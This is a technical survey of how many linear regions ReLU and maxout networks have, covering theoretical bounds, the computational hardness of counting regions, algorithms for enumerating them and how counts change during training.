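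Hanin and Rolnick's proof yields T = 32 × C_grad × C_bias, although they do not state a value for T. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) uses the same value in its generalisation. For independent biases, C_bias is the peak of the bias density, which is about 0.4/σ for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Depth can affect the bound on the number of regions through C_grad. Under He initialisation, Hanin and Rolnick bound C_grad by an expression that grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over all hidden layers. Three layers of 32 neurons give a sum of 0.09, but fifty layers of five neurons give a sum of 10. The bound on C_grad is therefore independent of depth only if width grows with depth.

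Hanin and Rolnick give a heuristic argument that deep and shallow networks have similar numbers of regions, which an upper bound alone does not show. Inside any region of the earlier layers, a new neuron's boundary is a piece of a hyperplane perpendicular to the neuron's gradient. He initialisation gives this gradient the same covariance in every layer, so a neuron in the tenth layer should cut the input space about as often as one in the first. The average number of regions over the whole input space should then be about N^d/d!, as it is for a single layer with many more neurons than inputs.

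### Ninety-six neurons and two inputs

The estimate for 96 neurons and two inputs is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. A single layer of 96 neurons has exactly 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions for almost all weights. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions of random networks with three layers of 32 neurons and found about 4,608.

In a network with three layers of 32 units, each layer can divide an existing region into at most 529 parts, so the network has at most 529³, or about 148 million, regions. The folding construction of Serra and colleagues reaches about 44 million. The maximum is therefore between 9,600 and 32,000 times the typical count.

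The gap comes from how many regions each new neuron splits. When 95 straight lines have made 4,561 regions, a 96th line splits only 96 of them. In the folding network, the first neuron of the last layer splits all 83,521 regions that the earlier layers have made.

The theorem establishes how the average number of regions grows with N, but its bound is too loose to give the estimate of 4,608, which is based on the heuristic argument and on the counts. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments used biases with a standard deviation of 0.001, so C_bias is about 400. He initialisation makes the average squared length of the gradient equal to 2, so C_grad is at least √2. T is then at least 18,000, and the bound for a square of side 1 exceeds 1.5 trillion, far more than the worst case of 148 million.

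The estimate of N²/2 regions for N neurons can also be wrong for narrow layers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows two randomly initialised networks with two inputs. One has two layers of ten neurons and 114 regions, well below the estimate of 200. The other has five layers of five neurons and 110 regions, compared with an estimate of about 313. The deeper network shows no sign of exponential growth.

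All these results concern averages, and the number of regions in a deep network varies from one draw to the next. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects this variation more than it affects the mean, but they do not prove it.

### Rescaling the biases

Multiplying every bias by the same positive number c leaves the number of regions unchanged. In the first layer, the weighted sum at the input cx with bias cb is c(w·x + b), which has the same sign as w·x + b. The layer's outputs are also multiplied by c, so the same argument applies to each later layer. The new network therefore has the same activation pattern at cx as the old one had at x, and its regions are the old regions scaled by c.

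The number of regions per unit of volume does change, by a factor of 1/c^d. With two inputs, doubling the biases reduces this density to a quarter. The theorem's bound changes in the same way, because doubling the biases halves C_bias. For a first-layer neuron with one input, the formula of Kogan and colleagues gives a 96% probability that the neuron switches at an input between −1 and 1 when σ = 0.1, 61% when σ = 1 and 9% when σ = 10. Verification depends on the local density of regions rather than the total number.

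Multiplying all weights by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases in layer k by c^k, so the equivalent change in the biases differs between layers. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that the total number of regions stays roughly the same. In their experiments with two inputs, the number depended little on the scale of the weights.

### Inputs on a curved surface

Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. A common hypothesis is that they lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) extends the one-dimensional result and its higher-dimensional analogues to such surfaces.

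For a surface of dimension q, they consider the places where k neurons switch at once. The average size of this set, per unit of the surface's own volume, is at most

C(N, k) × (2 × C_grad × C_bias × C_M)^k, for k ≤ q.

The constant C_M reflects how much the gradients shrink when one keeps only their components along the surface. When k = q, the set consists of isolated points, the corners of the regions on the surface. Their number grows at most like N^q, regardless of the number of input coordinates. This suggests that the number of regions on the surface also grows at most like N^q, although Tiwari and Konidaris state their bounds only for boundaries. They leave open whether a matching lower bound holds.

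Their experiments with curves fit the prediction. A network with 26 neurons had close to 26 regions along both a circle and a tractrix (a curve with a sharp point), though the tractrix had somewhat more. Placing the circle in higher-dimensional spaces did not noticeably change the count.

They also trained a network on images of faces from paintings, with random labels. They used an image generator to produce a curve of realistic faces between two images, and compared this curve with the straight line between the same endpoints. The density of regions was significantly lower on the curve.

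The lower exponent does not directly apply to verification. A robustness proof has to cover every small change to an image's pixels, and many of these changes move the image off the surface of realistic images.

### Maxout units

A maxout unit of rank K outputs the largest of K affine functions of its inputs. The ReLU is the special case with K = 2 in which one of the functions is always zero. Tseran and Montúfar show that, under the same kind of conditions, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most

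(TKN)^d × C(dK, 2d) / d!

when N ≥ d. For fixed d, this is polynomial in both N and K. The maximum for L layers of width n grows like (nK)^(dL), which is exponential in depth.

Even a single maxout layer can have different numbers of regions for different generic weights. A unit with one input and K = 3 linear functions outputs the maximum of three straight lines. If the line with the middle slope is below the other two where they cross, the function has two pieces, and otherwise it has three. Both cases have positive probability. With independent, normally distributed parameters, the expected number of regions per unit grows only logarithmically with K.

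Tseran and Montúfar also prove that, for almost all parameters, a maxout network has at least as many linear regions as n₁ hyperplanes in general position create in the input space, where n₁ is the width of the first layer. Deep ReLU networks have no such guarantee, because all the units in a later layer can output zero, which merges regions.

In experiments with two inputs, the total number of units affected the number of regions more than depth did. With high-rank units, deeper networks sometimes had fewer regions than shallow ones.

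The same method applies to the decision boundary, where a classifier changes from one class to another. For two classes, the expected number of flat pieces in this boundary grows at most like N^(d−1), one power lower than the number of regions. A similar result holds for ReLU networks.

### Where the theorem gives little or no information

An image classifier used as a theoretical test case can have fewer neurons than inputs. For example, a network with three layers of 64 neurons has N = 192 neurons, well below its d = 784 inputs. The theorem then gives only 2¹⁹² regions per unit of volume, which is the number of conceivable activation patterns. Hanin and Rolnick therefore count regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space, where the relevant exponent is two.

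The theorem does not cover networks with tied weights, such as those with convolutional layers. Neurons that share a filter often share a bias too, and two identical biases have no joint density, so the second condition fails. Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for convolutional networks but have not checked the details.

Networks whose biases are all zero, a common choice at initialization, also violate the conditions, because no finite C_bias exists. But setting the biases to zero cannot increase the total number of regions. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number does not change its activation pattern, so every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Far from the origin, any fixed biases are negligible compared with the weighted sums, so a network with biases has at least one region for each cone of the same network without them.

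Removing biases can greatly reduce the number of regions. A single layer of 96 neurons with two inputs has 4,657 regions with generic biases but only 192 without biases. For deeper networks, Hanin and Rolnick estimate that the number of regions grows at most as about d × N^(d−1). With one input, *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) shows that a layer of 128 neurons with zero biases is exactly linear between 0 and 1, since every neuron switches at the origin.

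Trained weights can satisfy all four conditions, because the theorem allows strong correlations between parameters. But training can raise T by making gradients steeper or biases more concentrated, and the theorem does not limit T. Doubling T multiplies the bound by 2^d, which is 4 for two inputs and about 10²³⁶ for 784. Hanin and Rolnick believe that C_grad stays bounded in extremely wide networks, whose gradients change little in training, but they have not verified every step. For other networks they rely on experiments, in which the counts after training were comparable to those at the start.

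## How hard is it to count regions, and how is it done?

Bounds and averages describe an architecture or a random draw of weights, so finding how many regions one particular network has requires counting them. Stargalla and colleagues prove that this is hard in general. With one hidden layer, exact counting is already intractable under all six definitions of a region, by the usual standards of complexity theory. With two hidden layers, even telling whether a network has more than one region is hard under four of the definitions. Still, programs have listed every region of small networks that have several million regions.

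### P, NP and #P

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. For a network, that length is the number of bits needed to write down its weights and biases. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

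The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given logical formula true. Such an assignment is quick to check, even though finding one may take very long. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy the formula.

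A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, so they expect no polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. A #P-hard problem is at least as difficult, because knowing the number of certificates tells us whether any exist.

### One hidden layer

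Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is easy. It has more than one activation region if any neuron has a nonzero weight. Under the four definitions that depend only on the function, it has more than one region unless the function is affine, which requires all the neurons' creases to cancel. To check this, an algorithm groups the neurons that share a hyperplane. Suppose neuron i in a group has weighted sum cᵢg(x), where g is the same for the whole group, and output weight aᵢ. The group's creases cancel exactly when the sum of aᵢ|cᵢ| is zero. For the earlier network max(0, x) − max(0, −x), the sum is 1 − 1 = 0.

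Exact counting is #P-hard, even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Any graph, meaning a set of numbered points with edges between some of them, can be turned into a network with one neuron max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) for each edge. Each neuron switches where xᵢ = xⱼ, so a region fixes which of the two coordinates is larger for every edge. We can record this by drawing an arrow on each edge toward the larger coordinate. The arrows can never form a cycle, because no number is larger than itself. A triangle has eight ways to place three arrows and two of them are cycles, so its network has six regions, one for each ordering of three numbers. Counting a graph's cycle-free arrow placements is known to be #P-complete, and Linial used this to show that counting the cells of a hyperplane arrangement is also #P-complete.

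Stargalla and colleagues extend the result to networks by orienting the neurons so that all of them are on at some common point, and adding up their outputs. The network then computes a different affine function on each cell. If two cells had the same function, the weights of the neurons on only in the first cell would have the same total as the weights of those on only in the second. But at a point inside the first cell, the weighted sums are positive for the first group and negative for the second, so the totals cannot be equal. Each cell is therefore one region under all six definitions.

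These hard cases arise only for special weights. For generic weights and biases, the hyperplanes are in general position, and the formula Z(n, d) gives the count directly. The three planes in the triangle's network are not in general position, because they all meet along a single line. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within a polynomial factor for every network with one hidden layer, because the same question is open for hyperplane arrangements.

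### Two hidden layers and satisfiability

With two hidden layers, deciding whether the function has more than one piece is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input per variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause is a list of variables or negated variables of which at least one must be true. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂", the first layer contains the neuron

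max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂)).

When the inputs are zeros and ones, this neuron outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. Let p(x) be the sum of these outputs over all clauses. A natural candidate for the network is max(0, ε − p(x)) with a small positive ε. It is positive at every satisfying assignment and zero at every other corner of the unit cube.

The trouble is that inputs can also be fractions. No assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", yet every penalty is zero at (1/2, 1/2). Stargalla and colleagues remove such false solutions with the function

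τ(x) = −min(|x|, |x − 1|),

which is minus the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Four neurons in the first layer are enough to compute it. The sum T(x) = τ(x₁) + … + τ(xₙ) is zero at the corners of the cube and negative everywhere else. The finished network computes

f(x) = max(0, ε + T(x) − p(x)), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

If some coordinate is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, then T(x) is at most −ε and f is zero. Every other input differs from some corner by less than ε in each coordinate. If that corner violates a clause, the clause's penalty is 1 at the corner. The clause contains at most n variables, so its penalty at the input is at least 1 − nε = ε, and f is again zero. At a satisfying corner, T and p are both zero and f equals ε.

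The function is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise it has a small bump at each solution. For the four clauses above, it is zero everywhere. Deleting "x₁ or not x₂" makes (0, 1) a solution, and f(0, 1) is then 1/3. An algorithm that could tell whether such a network has more than one linear region would therefore solve SAT. The problem is also in NP, because two activation patterns with different affine functions are enough to verify a "yes" answer.

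For n variables and m clauses, the network has only 4n + m neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second. Wang's earlier proof needed networks whose depth grew with the number of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues extend their proof to every fixed depth of two or more hidden layers. They also show that deciding whether a network has more than K regions is NP-hard for any fixed K, not only K = 1.

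The network has many activation regions whether or not the formula has a solution, since the neurons in T switch in either case. It is hard to tell whether the function changes from one region to another. The same construction shows that network equivalence, or deciding whether two networks compute the same function, is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one. (coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates.) An algorithm that could decide whether f is equivalent to a network that always outputs zero would also decide whether the formula has a solution. For networks with one hidden layer, equivalence can be decided in polynomial time.

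### Approximation, time and memory

Near a solution, the bump of f may consist of many linear regions, and their number depends on the formula. A third hidden layer removes this dependence by taking the minimum of f and a lower bump of fixed shape, so that each solution contributes exactly 2ⁿ regions. A formula with k solutions gives a network with 1 + k × 2ⁿ open connected regions. With n = 20 variables, the network has either one region or at least 1,048,577, and it is NP-hard to tell which. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2ⁿ.

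For two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues place k copies of the original network side by side, each with its own inputs, and add the outputs. The combined network has one region if the original is zero everywhere and at least 2^k if the original has a bump, because each copy can be on its zero piece or on a bump independently of the others. This rules out approximation within a factor of 2^(n^c) for any constant c below 1, where n is the total number of inputs. Random sampling does not avoid the problem, because with three or more hidden layers, a randomised polynomial-time method that came within any chosen percentage of the true count with probability 3/4 would also solve SAT.

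The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that SAT with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, counting the linear regions of a network with two or more hidden layers takes time exponential in the number of inputs in the worst case.

Activation regions and distinct affine functions can both be counted in polynomial memory, though the methods below take exponential time. To count activation regions, a program can run through all 2^N on/off patterns of N neurons, test each one with linear programs and keep only a running total. Counting distinct affine functions this way would require a list of those already seen. Stargalla and colleagues avoid the list by running through every affine function whose coefficients are short enough to occur and searching for a region where the network computes it. It is not clear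 that any finite algorithm can find the smallest number of convex pieces (R₃).

Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether the NP-hardness and approximation results for deeper networks extend to activation regions, the kind that a region-by-region verifier checks. All the hardness results concern the worst case, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks may allow faster algorithms.

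### Splitting the input space neuron by neuron

When there are many more neurons than inputs, most of the 2^N patterns are empty, and a tree search can skip them in bulk. The search starts with the whole input set as a single piece and takes the neurons in order, layer by layer. On each piece, the neuron's weighted sum z is affine, so two linear programs find its smallest and largest values. If z takes both signs, the neuron splits the piece in two. Otherwise the piece stays whole, and the search drops every pattern that pairs this piece with the neuron's impossible state.

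In the earlier example in the plane, adding the three lines one at a time raises the count from one to two, then four, then seven, and adding the hexagon neuron raises it to 13. For a single layer of 96 neurons with two inputs, whose lines are in general position, the search makes 147,536 such tests and finds 4,657 regions. Trying every pattern would take about 8 × 10²⁸ tests.

*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) uses a tree search of this kind that also handles skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. For a fixed activation pattern, this sum is still affine, so only the formulas for the inequalities change.

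In *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, Berzins (2023) argues that splitting regions repeats work and proposes splitting edges instead. With ten inputs and generic weights, 512 regions surround each edge, so a method that handles each region separately processes the same edge 512 times. A neuron cuts an edge exactly when its pre-activation z has opposite signs at the two ends, and interpolating between the ends gives the new corner.

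Another drawback is that the full list of regions appears only at the end. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, call such methods top-down and contrast them with bottom-up methods, which start from one region, move to its neighbours and can stop at any time.

### Crossing from region to region

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, describe a bottom-up method of this type:

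1. Choose an input that is not on any boundary, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequality that each neuron contributes to the region.
3. Discard the redundant inequalities. For each one, a linear program finds how far the region would extend in that direction if only the other inequalities applied. If the region would not extend any further, the inequality is redundant.
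4. Each remaining inequality is a wall with another region behind it. Work out the neighbour's activation pattern, and put it in a queue if it is new.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

The method reaches every region because a path through walls connects any two regions. In step 3, a quick preliminary test with a bounding box removed up to 90% of the redundant inequalities in Vincent and Schwager's experiments.

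For generic weights, step 4 requires flipping only one neuron, but in special networks several neurons can switch at the same wall. In the six-definitions example of Stargalla and colleagues, crossing the right half of the horizontal axis switches four neurons at once: b, c and the two second-layer neurons that pass on their outputs. Flipping only one of the four would produce a pattern that no input has. Vincent and Schwager therefore find all the neurons whose boundaries coincide with the wall and reset each according to its inequality on the far side.

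Xu and colleagues search layer by layer. They first move among the regions of the first layer, then search inside each one for the regions of the second layer, and so on. Within each search the earlier layers' patterns are fixed, so crossing a wall reverses one inequality and leaves the others unchanged.

Gaines and Bi show that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the width and depth of the network. This limits the number of crossings, even though a region of a network with N neurons could have up to N walls.

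The proof adds the neurons one at a time. Suppose the existing boundaries divide a new neuron's bent hyperplane into P pieces that meet along Q seams. By the counting rule for bent hyperplanes, adding the neuron creates P new regions. It also creates P + Q new walls, because each piece is a new wall and, at each seam, the bent hyperplane cuts an existing wall in two. The bent hyperplane is itself a complex of dimension d − 1, so by induction Q is at most (d − 1)P. Each step therefore adds at most d walls per new region. Every wall borders two regions, so the average number of neighbours per region is at most 2d. In the hexagon example, P and Q are both six. The network goes from 7 regions and 9 walls to 13 regions and 21 walls, and the average rises from about 2.6 to 3.2, still below the bound of 4.

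Gaines and Bi listed all the regions of small networks trained on synthetic data. The table gives averages for networks with 16 neurons per layer.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Average neighbours | Upper bound (2d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2,517 | 7.32 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 42,243 | 7.72 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 624,000 | 7.85 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 6,884.87 | 9.02 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 269,000 | 9.61 | 10 |
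| 5 | 4 | 5,030,000 | 9.80 | 10 |

The single-layer rows can be used to check the search. With four inputs, the search found 2,517 regions, exactly the number given by the formula for general position. With five inputs, the formula gives 6,885, but the searches found an average of 6,884.87, so some of them missed a region, presumably because of rounding errors in the linear programs. Gaines and Bi loosen each inequality slightly while testing it to reduce such errors.

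The bound limits the number of crossings but not the computation needed to find the walls. The largest networks in the table have about 25 million walls each. To find them, the search must test 64 inequalities in each of five million regions, which takes about 320 million linear programs. The bound also applies only to the average number of neighbours per region. Gaines and Bi found that, in networks trained on real data, regions containing training examples tend to have more than 2d neighbours.

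They also study the diameter, which is the largest number of walls that the shortest path between two regions can cross. For ℓ hidden layers of width at most m, it is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. This is because the network has a single input along a straight line between two regions, and a single-input network has at most (m + 1)^ℓ pieces. For four layers of 16 neurons the bound is 83,521, but the estimated diameters are only about 76 with four inputs and 71 with five. These estimates are midpoints between an upper and a lower bound, and they can be too high. For example, the estimate for four neurons and four inputs is 5.5, but the true diameter is 4. Even so, the estimates suggest that a search that spreads out evenly from any region reaches all the others within a few dozen rounds, and most of the work in each round can run in parallel.

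Gaines and Bi released their code as a Python library called Relucent, which can distribute the search over several processes. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the library avoids computing the corners of regions, which makes local search faster in higher dimensions. This helps because a region can have many more corners than walls. A ten-dimensional cube, for example, has 20 walls and 1,024 corners.

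The number of regions still limits how far a search can go. For a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained on California housing data, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after eight million regions. If the estimate N^d/d! for random networks is roughly right here, the network has more than a trillion regions, and the search covered less than 0.001% of them.

### Counting with an integer program

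Serra and colleagues count regions without listing their walls or corners. They describe the network by a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each neuron with weighted sum w·x + b, the program has a variable h for the output, a variable g for the output the neuron would have if its sign were reversed, and a variable s that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

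w·x + b = h − g, 0 ≤ h ≤ Ms, 0 ≤ g ≤ M(1 − s).

M is a large constant. If s = 1, the constraints force g to zero, so h equals the weighted sum. If s = 0, they force h to zero. Each activation pattern that occurs in the input set is one feasible setting of the s variables, and the solver counts these settings by continuing to search after it finds the first.

On a boundary, where w·x + b = 0, both values of s are feasible, so the solver could count patterns that have no region of their own. To prevent this, Serra and colleagues add a variable that is at most the output of every neuron that is on, and have the solver maximise it. They count a pattern only if this maximum is positive, which means that some input gives all of the pattern's "on" neurons a positive output.

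On a bounded input set, M must be at least as large as any value that h or g can take. On the whole input space these values may be unbounded, but a large enough M still gives the right count because the solver needs only one point from each region. A smaller M makes the solver faster and more accurate, so for bounded inputs Serra and colleagues compute a separate M for each neuron from the input range.

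They applied the method to classifiers of MNIST digits with 22 neurons split between two hidden layers, training ten networks for each split. They counted regions over all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. An exact count was possible even with 784 inputs, which would make a search based on corners infeasible. The running time depended heavily on the split. Compared with the median for layers of 1 and 21, the median was about 60,000 times as long for layers of 11 and 11, and about 450,000 times as long for layers of 19 and 3. Their upper bound on the number of regions varies in a similar way, from 23 for layers of 1 and 21 to 2.4 million for 11 and 11 and 4.2 million for 19 and 3.

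### Exact counts in a plane

For larger networks, an exact count is still possible on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Three images p, q and r define a plane whose points are p + s(q − p) + t(r − p). Substituting this expression into the first layer gives a network with the same later layers but only s and t as inputs. Its regions are the pieces into which the original regions divide the plane.

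Regions in a plane are polygons, which are simple to split and require no linear programming. An algorithm stores the corners of each polygon in order and evaluates the next neuron's weighted sum at each corner. If all the values have the same sign, the polygon stays whole. Otherwise the neuron's boundary crosses two of the polygon's edges, and interpolating along those edges gives the two new corners. SplineCam, which Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues published in 2023, computes exact regions on bounded two-dimensional slices and draws them together with the decision boundary. If the estimate of N²/2 regions for N neurons holds, a slice through a network of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 regions, which a computer can enumerate.

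### Estimates for larger networks

Vincent and Schwager observe that networks with only a few hundred neurons can have between 100,000 and a million regions in a given input set, and that nobody has shown how to estimate the number accurately without listing every region. Researchers therefore settle for partial counts.

Counting the regions along a line takes the least computation of any partial count. Within a region, every neuron's weighted sum is affine along the line, so a program can compute where each neuron would next switch and jump to the nearest of these points. The count is exact for the line but is a poor guide to the total. For example, a typical straight path crosses 101 regions whether the plane is divided by 100 parallel lines, which create 101 regions in total, or by 100 lines in general position, which create 5,051.

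Counting regions on a two-dimensional slice can mislead in the same way. In three-dimensional space, 100 planes that are all perpendicular to the floor but otherwise in general position make 5,051 regions, while 100 planes in general position make 166,751. A typical two-dimensional slice contains 5,051 regions in either case. Slices through training images also show only the area around the chosen images.

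In random sampling, a program draws many inputs from the whole input set, records their activation patterns and counts the different ones. This gives a lower bound, because every recorded pattern occurs, but small regions are easy to miss. If a million regions all had the same volume, a million samples would find about 63% of them on average. For an even chance of hitting a region that fills a billionth of the input set, the program needs about 700 million samples.

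Sampling can fail badly on the satisfiability networks. For a formula with 20 variables and one solution, the bump fills less than 10⁻²¹ of the smallest box that is sure to contain it. Samples from that box would almost certainly all give an output of zero, so the function would appear to have a single piece. Some programs instead look for new regions by taking small random steps from known ones. Xu and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee finding every region either.

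*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* combines the integer program with random parity constraints. Each constraint requires the number of active neurons in a random set to be even or odd, with the parity chosen by a fair coin flip. A given activation pattern satisfies it with probability 1/2. After r independent constraints, a network with R patterns has R/2^r left on average, so the probability that any are left is at most R/2^r.

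Suppose the solver finds a surviving pattern in each of ten independent trials with r = 20. If the network had 2¹⁹ patterns or fewer, the chance of this would be at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The network therefore very probably has more than 524,288 patterns. This method is much faster than exact counting, but it gives only a lower bound. Constraints that involve few neurons are easier for the solver, but they tend to keep or remove similar patterns together, so the bound can be far below the true number.

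## How does the number of regions change during training?

Training usually leaves the number of regions within a small factor of its starting value. For networks that learn to classify images of digits, the count falls slightly at first and then recovers. With two-dimensional inputs it can double or quadruple, and when a network cannot fit its data, nearly all the regions near the data can disappear. Ordinary training did not bring the count close to the theoretical maximum in any of these experiments, which counted regions on lines, planes and small boxes because exact counts are feasible there.

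### Lines and planes through digit images

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 passes through the training data. In each of six runs, they counted the regions along each of 100 infinite lines through the origin and a random training image. The count started close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training, and then rose again. It always stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value, while the networks reached test accuracies of 95–98%.

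Hanin and Rolnick found the same pattern on planes through the origin and two training images, averaging over five planes in each of ten runs. For N neurons, the number of regions started near N²/2 (1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons), then dipped slightly and rebounded.

*The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (Qi and Wei, 2023) repeated the counts of regions along lines for networks with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The count again stayed close to the number of neurons over 100 epochs and ten runs per network.

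Part of this stability follows from geometry. A first-layer neuron's weighted sum is affine along a line, so the neuron switches exactly once unless the sum is constant. Training can move this boundary but cannot remove it or add another. In a network with three layers of 32 neurons, the first layer therefore contributes 32 of the roughly 96 boundaries throughout training, and only the later layers can change the count. Similarly, for almost all weights, a network with one hidden layer has the same total number of regions before and after training.

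### Tasks that reward extra regions

MNIST is an easy task that a network may not need more regions to solve, so Hanin and Rolnick tried tasks on which extra regions should help. They first replaced some MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. For three layers of 32 neurons, the predicted count is about 96 regions per line. Over 40 runs, networks with more random labels to memorise ended with slightly more regions.

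They then trained the same kind of network for 2,000 epochs to memorise random points in the plane, each with one of two random labels. The count started near the predicted 4,608 and rose during training. It rose more when there was more to memorise, but still only by a small factor. The largest task was an exception, because the network essentially failed to learn it.

Other training settings had little effect on the number of regions. With 5,000 points, a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 10⁻³ produced the most regions, and training failed at a rate of 10⁻². The scale of the initial weights also had little effect, although networks with larger initial weights had more regions at a given accuracy. A poorly chosen scale made high accuracy hard to reach.

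Hanin and Rolnick suggest that gradient-based training has difficulty finding the steep functions or finely matched biases that a very high count requires. An experiment by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, is consistent with this. They trained three-layer networks on functions of one variable with a known number of straight pieces. The upper bound on pieces implies that a function with eight pieces needs at least three neurons, but the smallest network that learned one to within 0.02 had 150. With 24 or 32 pieces, no network of up to 192 neurons succeeded.

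These limits apply to ordinary training. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) presents a way to give networks exponentially many regions at the start and keep them during training.

### Counts in a square

Qi and Wei also counted every region in a square containing all the data. Their first dataset had 1,000 points forming two interlocking half-moons. After 100 epochs, the count had risen from 206 to 467 for three layers of 16 neurons, from 1,151 to 1,725 for layers of 32, and from 4,112 to 7,082 for layers of 64. On a second dataset, with five classes arranged as nested rings, the count more than doubled for all three networks.

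These increases are consistent with the smaller increases along lines. If the boundaries become 1.4 times as dense along every line, the number of regions in a given area roughly doubles.

Qi and colleagues also counted regions while training a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels. The table gives the average counts over five runs.

| Random points | Start | Epoch 10 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
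|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 44 | 41 |

The final count is highest for 500 points and collapses for 5,000 and 10,000. Qi and colleagues attribute the collapse to the task being too complex for the network to fit with their training procedure. The network has only 2,274 weights and biases, so it is unlikely to memorise 10,000 random labels. If it fails to memorise them, it can still keep its average error low by giving both labels a probability near one half everywhere, and a nearly constant output needs few regions.

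Most of the missing regions still exist but now lie outside the square. For almost all weights, the 32 lines of the first layer alone divide the whole plane into 529 regions, so a count of 41 in the square means many boundaries now lie outside it. The starting count of about 1,151 is also only a quarter of the 4,608 regions predicted for the whole plane, presumably because many boundaries start outside the square.

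How far the count falls depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, the count at epoch 10,000 was 452 in the standard set-up, which used the Adam optimiser. With plain stochastic gradient descent it was 962, only 16% below the starting count. The starting counts vary little between the five runs, with standard deviations of at most 3. Independently drawn weights would normally give a much wider spread, so the runs probably began from nearly the same weights and may understate how much results differ between networks.

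Qi and colleagues counted regions in a three-dimensional cube over 100 epochs. A network with three layers of 32 neurons started with about 12,657 regions. It ended with 12,209 after training on 10,000 randomly labelled points and with 6,163 after training on 100,000. With layers of 16 neurons and 10,000 points, the count rose from 868 to 1,281.

Joyce and Verschelde compared networks with and without skip connections on four functions, with ten trials each. The networks with skip connections had more regions on average at every stage, including before training, although both kinds had the same number of neurons.

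### Why the count dips and rebounds

Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from inputs to the nearest region boundary. For an input x, this distance is the smallest value of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖ over all neurons, where z is a neuron's weighted sum including its bias. They averaged this distance over 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as MNIST. In networks with N neurons, the average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. It rose quickly at first, as the number of regions fell, and then declined more slowly.

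This suggests that regions first expand and then contract. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that this happens because networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual examples, as earlier evidence suggests. Large regions would be enough for the patterns, and smaller ones would then form around single images.

In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) looked for the same pattern around individual data points. They trained networks with two or three hidden layers to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in images reduced to 6 by 6 pixels. Every two epochs during 20 epochs of training, they bounded the number of regions in a ball of radius 0.4 around each of 1,000 training images.

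Their method finds the neurons that might switch somewhere inside the ball. Moving a distance r from the centre changes a first-layer neuron's weighted sum by at most r‖w‖, where w is its list of weights. If the sum at the centre is further from zero than that, the neuron cannot switch in the ball. The method then propagates similar bounds through the later layers. If C neurons in the network might switch, the ball intersects at most 2^C regions.

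The average bound fell in the first several epochs and then rose. It did the same around test images and random images, though less clearly around the random ones. Since the bound doubles with each additional neuron, a few points with large C can dominate the average. The later rise could also come partly from looser estimates rather than more regions. The bound is more reliable when C = 0, because the ball then certainly lies inside a single region. The number of training images with C = 0 almost always grew until training converged, although it sometimes fell slightly just before convergence.

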